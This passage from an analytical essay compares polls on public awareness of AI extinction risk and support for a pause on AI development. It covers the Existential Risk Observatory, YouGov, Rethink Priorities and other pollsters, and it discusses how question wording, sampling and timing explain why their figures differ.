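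The Observatory's combined total of Yes and Maybe answers is accurately described as the share of people who "support or might support" a pause. There is some case for counting the undecided as supporters, since many of them might accept a pause if a government proposed one. PauseAI's list also includes a Sentience Institute survey in which 69% of Americans supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. That is closer to the Observatory's combined total than to its Yes figure, which may mean that many people who answer Maybe lean towards a pause.

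The same ambiguity affects Barten's claim that people who are aware of the risk often support far-reaching measures, such as a government-mandated pause. The Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* (2025) extends the claim to some people who are unaware but gives no percentages, so readers can't tell how common this support is or whether it includes people who answered "Maybe". A higher rate of support among people who are aware would not prove that awareness produces support, because people who already distrust AI companies may be more likely both to think of AI as a danger and to want it stopped.

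### From agreement to action

The Existential Risk Observatory also asked participants to rate, from 0 to 10, how likely they would be to vote in a referendum on a pause. The mean rose by 1.5 points after the CNN item and Yudkowsky's article, by 1.2 after the CNBC item, and by 0.3 or less after the two Fox News items. This was the study's closest measure of political action, but it measured only intended turnout, so someone determined to vote against a pause could also answer 10.

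In October 2025 *From Catastrophic to Concrete* tested more directly which messages might move people to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. It presented 1,063 Americans with sets of four messages, drawn from 18 written for the study on six themes, and they chose the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and those about children also did well. Extinction ranked last of the six themes overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

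This is compatible with the Observatory's results, since people can accept that AI might cause human extinction, and even answer Yes to a pause, while finding a threat to their job a better reason to write to Congress. The method also only ranks themes by preference, so a theme can come last of six and still persuade many people, and nobody in the test signed anything. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* that talk of extinction does not seem to displace other worries.

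*From Catastrophic to Concrete* argues that public pressure over everyday harms would make AI a more important political issue and so create demand for measures against the larger risks. That may be right, but voters worried about jobs could be satisfied with retraining schemes or unemployment insurance, neither of which would slow the training of a dangerous model. Barten wants regulation aimed specifically at preventing extinction, which probably requires some voters to care about extinction itself.

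## Dutch and British results, and what other pollsters found

The Existential Risk Observatory has also asked its question in the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. *British public perception of existential risks* (Elsey and Moss, 2024) cites its first results as about 11% awareness among Dutch respondents and 7% among Americans. The Dutch respondents, surveyed in December 2022, were probably the three groups of 50 who read Dutch-language articles in the first media study. With about 150 people, the margin of error is five percentage points, so chance could easily explain the gap between the two countries.

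PauseAI's list of polls gives a 2024 figure of 19% for "the Netherlands and the UK". It appears next to the 15% that the Observatory measured in the United States in April 2024, so it probably dates from about the same time. It is unclear whether 19% of people named AI in each country or in the two groups combined. If the figure holds for the Dutch alone, their awareness rose by eight points from the end of 2022, as much as American awareness did.

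### A British survey with almost the same question

Elsey and Moss's British survey for Rethink Priorities, conducted between 31 July and 2 August 2024, is the closest to an independent replication. Its weighted results come from 1,452 Prolific users. GPT-4o-mini sorted each answer into one of 20 categories, then separately checked that classification.

Climate change came first (58%), followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction (42%), pandemics (37%) and cosmic events such as asteroids (25%). Natural disasters were at 10% and AI at 9%.

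Barten said that at first glance these results looked much like the Observatory's own, which gave him confidence in both studies. Elsey and Moss also thought their 9% was roughly similar to the Observatory's results, but they were comparing it with the 7% and 11% from the first survey, which were well over a year old. The British result is less than half the 19% from 2024. Both organisations found that only a minority of people name AI, but they differ on how large that minority is.

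Chance probably doesn't explain the gap. The margin of error on the 9% is about 1.5 points, or somewhat more after weighting. The gap would fall within the normal range of chance only if the Observatory had surveyed about 60 British people or fewer.

Weighting can't easily explain the gap either. Even if one group of people gave all the AI answers, that group would have to be about twice as common in the Observatory's sample as in the British population to turn 9% into 19%. Elsey and Moss found no such concentration. Men tended to name AI more often than women did, but the data are also compatible with no difference.

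Coding could account for some of the gap, because the Observatory accepts "computers" while the British category covers only AI and robots. But for coding to explain the whole gap, one person in ten would have had to write "computers", or something similar, without mentioning AI or robots, and that seems far too many.

The wording may matter more. The Existential Risk Observatory asks for events that "could potentially" cause extinction, whereas Elsey and Moss asked for the most likely causes. Someone who thinks extinction from AI is possible but unlikely therefore has more reason to mention AI in the Observatory's surveys. The Observatory also asks about AI later in its surveys, and if the title or introduction revealed the subject, some respondents would have had AI in mind from the start. If the 19% is an average of the two countries, the British share could also be lower and the Dutch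 share higher. The Observatory could settle much of this by publishing the British answers and the full questionnaire.

Awareness could in principle also have actually fallen between the spring and the summer, but nothing in the news at the time gives much reason to expect that half the British people who named AI would stop doing so within a few months.

### Whether educated, liberal respondents name AI more often

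The British voters most likely to name AI were on the right, so there is little reason to think that a liberal sample inflates awareness. American polls show a similar political pattern when people have to choose among causes. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,444 US adults, also recruited on Prolific, for the single most likely cause of extinction. An estimated 6% of Republicans chose AI, compared with 3% of Democrats. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) let people choose up to three causes, and 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats chose "robots / artificial intelligence". Democrats probably chose AI less often because more of them chose climate change (56%, compared with 12% of Republicans).

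The effect on a sample like the Observatory's would be small. YouGov found that 14% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 chose AI, compared with 18% of those who voted for Donald Trump. If 74% of a sample had voted Democratic, which was Peter's figure for Prolific, these rates would give 15% overall, compared with 16% for an evenly divided sample.

Age and income could matter more than politics. Among people under 30, 21% chose AI, compared with 11% of those aged 65 or over. Among people with family incomes above $100,000, 21% chose it, compared with about 15% of everyone else. These subgroups contain only 200 to 300 people each, so the differences are uncertain. Still, having too many young or high-income people in a sample could raise measured awareness by more than the sample's liberal lean lowers it.

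The political pattern may also have changed since 2025. In 2023, YouGov found conservatives slightly more concerned than liberals about AI ending humanity, but by 2026 liberals were much more concerned than conservatives. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans call the risks of AI very serious. Respondents to these questions didn't have to choose between AI and climate change, so a liberal might be very worried about AI and still list three other causes. But a liberal sample may now give a figure that is too high.

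### How the form of the question changes the result

YouGov (2023) asked people in Britain to choose up to three likely causes of extinction from a list. The share choosing robots or AI rose from 5% in 2016 to 7% in February 2022 and 17% in 2023. No other cause gained over those last 15 months. This is good independent evidence that more people, at least in Britain, were connecting AI with extinction soon after ChatGPT's release. It also makes the Observatory's uncertain finding of a rise from 7% to 12% in the United States more believable.

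The 17% is nearly twice the 9% who named AI without a list a year later. The contrast is sharper than it looks, because YouGov's respondents gave fewer answers each, so most causes should have scored higher in the open survey. Unlike AI, climate change and pandemics did score higher there, at 58% and 37%, compared with 38% and 29% in YouGov's survey.

As Elsey and Moss suggested, a list may give people the idea or reassure those who are afraid of looking silly. In an April 2023 poll by Rethink Priorities, about 9% of Americans said that extinction from AI within ten years was at least moderately likely, but respondents guessed on average that 18% of the population would say so. The gap could be a sign of self-censorship, since people who are embarrassed by their own opinion may be franker about everyone else's. Rethink Priorities points out that respondents may also simply have guessed too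 high.

Timing is another possible explanation. YouGov asked its question just after the heads of the leading AI companies had signed the statement on extinction risk, when British newspapers were covering it widely. Elsey and Moss asked theirs more than a year later.

In the United States, other forms of the question have produced figures from 4% to 43%. The comparison includes three further polls: one by Rethink Priorities (2023) in June 2023, one by YouGov (2025) in June 2025, and one of 3,008 registered voters, described in The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026).

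| Question about AI and extinction | Pollster and date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single likeliest cause, from a list | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 4% chose AI |
| Up to three likely causes, from a list | YouGov, August 2025 | 16% chose AI |
| How likely within 50 years? | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 22% said at least moderately likely |
| How likely? | The Argument, May–June 2026 | 27% said likely |
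| Probability by 2100 | Rethink Priorities, June 2023 | Median 15% |
| How concerned are you? | YouGov, June 2025 | 43% very or somewhat concerned |

The 4% is so low mainly because respondents could choose only one cause, and 42% chose nuclear war. Someone who ranks AI second counts as aware in the Observatory's surveys but isn't included in the 4%.

Americans' answers were spread very unevenly around the median of 15%. An estimated 13% would say exactly zero, and the most common answer is about 1%, but a minority of high answers pulled the mean up to 26%. A campaigner and a sceptic could cite very different figures from the same poll.

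Questions about concern produce high figures partly because "concerned" can mean several things. Rethink Priorities notes that respondents may be saying how probable they think extinction is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel about it. Almost anyone could call human extinction concerning in the sense of bad. When Rethink Priorities asked how much people worried about AI's negative effects in their daily lives, 72% answered only a little or not at all. Similarly, only 6% of voters in The Argument's poll named AI as one of their two most important issues.

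YouGov's result from August 2025 is hard to reconcile with the Observatory's. If a list leads more people to mention AI, as it seems to have done in Britain, an open question should produce less than YouGov's 16%, but the Observatory's produced 24% four months later. The number of answers explains part of the gap, because YouGov's respondents chose only about 2.3 causes each, excluding those who answered "don't know". If they had all chosen three, and AI had gained in proportion, it would have reached about 21%. Awareness may also have risen in the meantime. Still, as in Britain, the Observatory's figure is higher than another pollster's results would suggest. Recruiting on Prolific can't be the whole reason, because Elsey and Moss did so too. The most likely causes are the words "could potentially" and whatever respondents saw before the question. Either would raise the results of all the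 Observatory's surveys, but would distort the trend less, as long as it changed nothing between surveys.

### Whether other polls rose between 2025 and 2026

YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth, including 20,810 adults in April 2023 and 1,099 in the spring of 2026 (YouGov, 2026).

| Poll | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
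| April 2023 | 46% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |
| 31 March – 2 April 2026 | 45% |

Concern rose eight points in the year to April 2026, which is probably more than chance. But six of those points came before July 2025, and the remaining two are well within the margin of error. Concern was also no higher in 2026 than three years earlier, whereas awareness in the Observatory's surveys doubled from 12% to 24% over roughly the same period, from April 2023 to December 2025.

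Both series could be right. Someone who had never thought about the subject could have told YouGov in 2023 that they were somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race, and by 2026 could have heard about it often enough to bring it up unprompted. That person's answer would change in the Observatory's survey but not in YouGov's. More than 40% of Americans already said they were concerned, so many people could have changed in this way. If so, the Observatory has measured AI coming to mind more easily, and the number of people worried about it may have grown much less.

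YouGov's question about AI may also pick up a general unease about technology. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* describes a survey from February and March 2026 in which 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. When YouGov named AI a month later, the figure was only four points higher.

Answers to a broader question have changed even less. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52% of Americans feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The figure rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and was 50% in 2025. This question is about AI in general, so most of the concern may have nothing to do with extinction.

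None of these polls can test Barten's idea that events in the summer of 2026 raised awareness, because YouGov finished interviewing on 2 April and Pew on 28 June, before the July incidents. Both pollsters would have missed the ten-point rise if all of it came later.

There is less evidence from after the summer. YouGov's September figures for concern about AI ending humanity are 61% among liberals and 44% among conservatives. If moderates fell somewhere between the two, national concern was probably around 50%, about five points higher than in the spring. That would be a modest increase, concentrated among liberals. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports that 73% of Americans are concerned about a potential threat from AI to human survival. This is far above anything YouGov has found, but a "potential threat" is easier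 to be concerned about than the end of the human race. Without an earlier result from the same question, we can't tell how much of the difference is due to the summer's news.

So no poll that asked the same question in both years found a rise like the Observatory's, from 24% to 34%, though none asked a question much like the Observatory's. The best check would be for YouGov to repeat its list of causes in the United States. If the share of Americans choosing AI had grown from 16% in the same proportion as the Observatory's figure, it would now be about 23%, a change that a sample of the usual size could detect.
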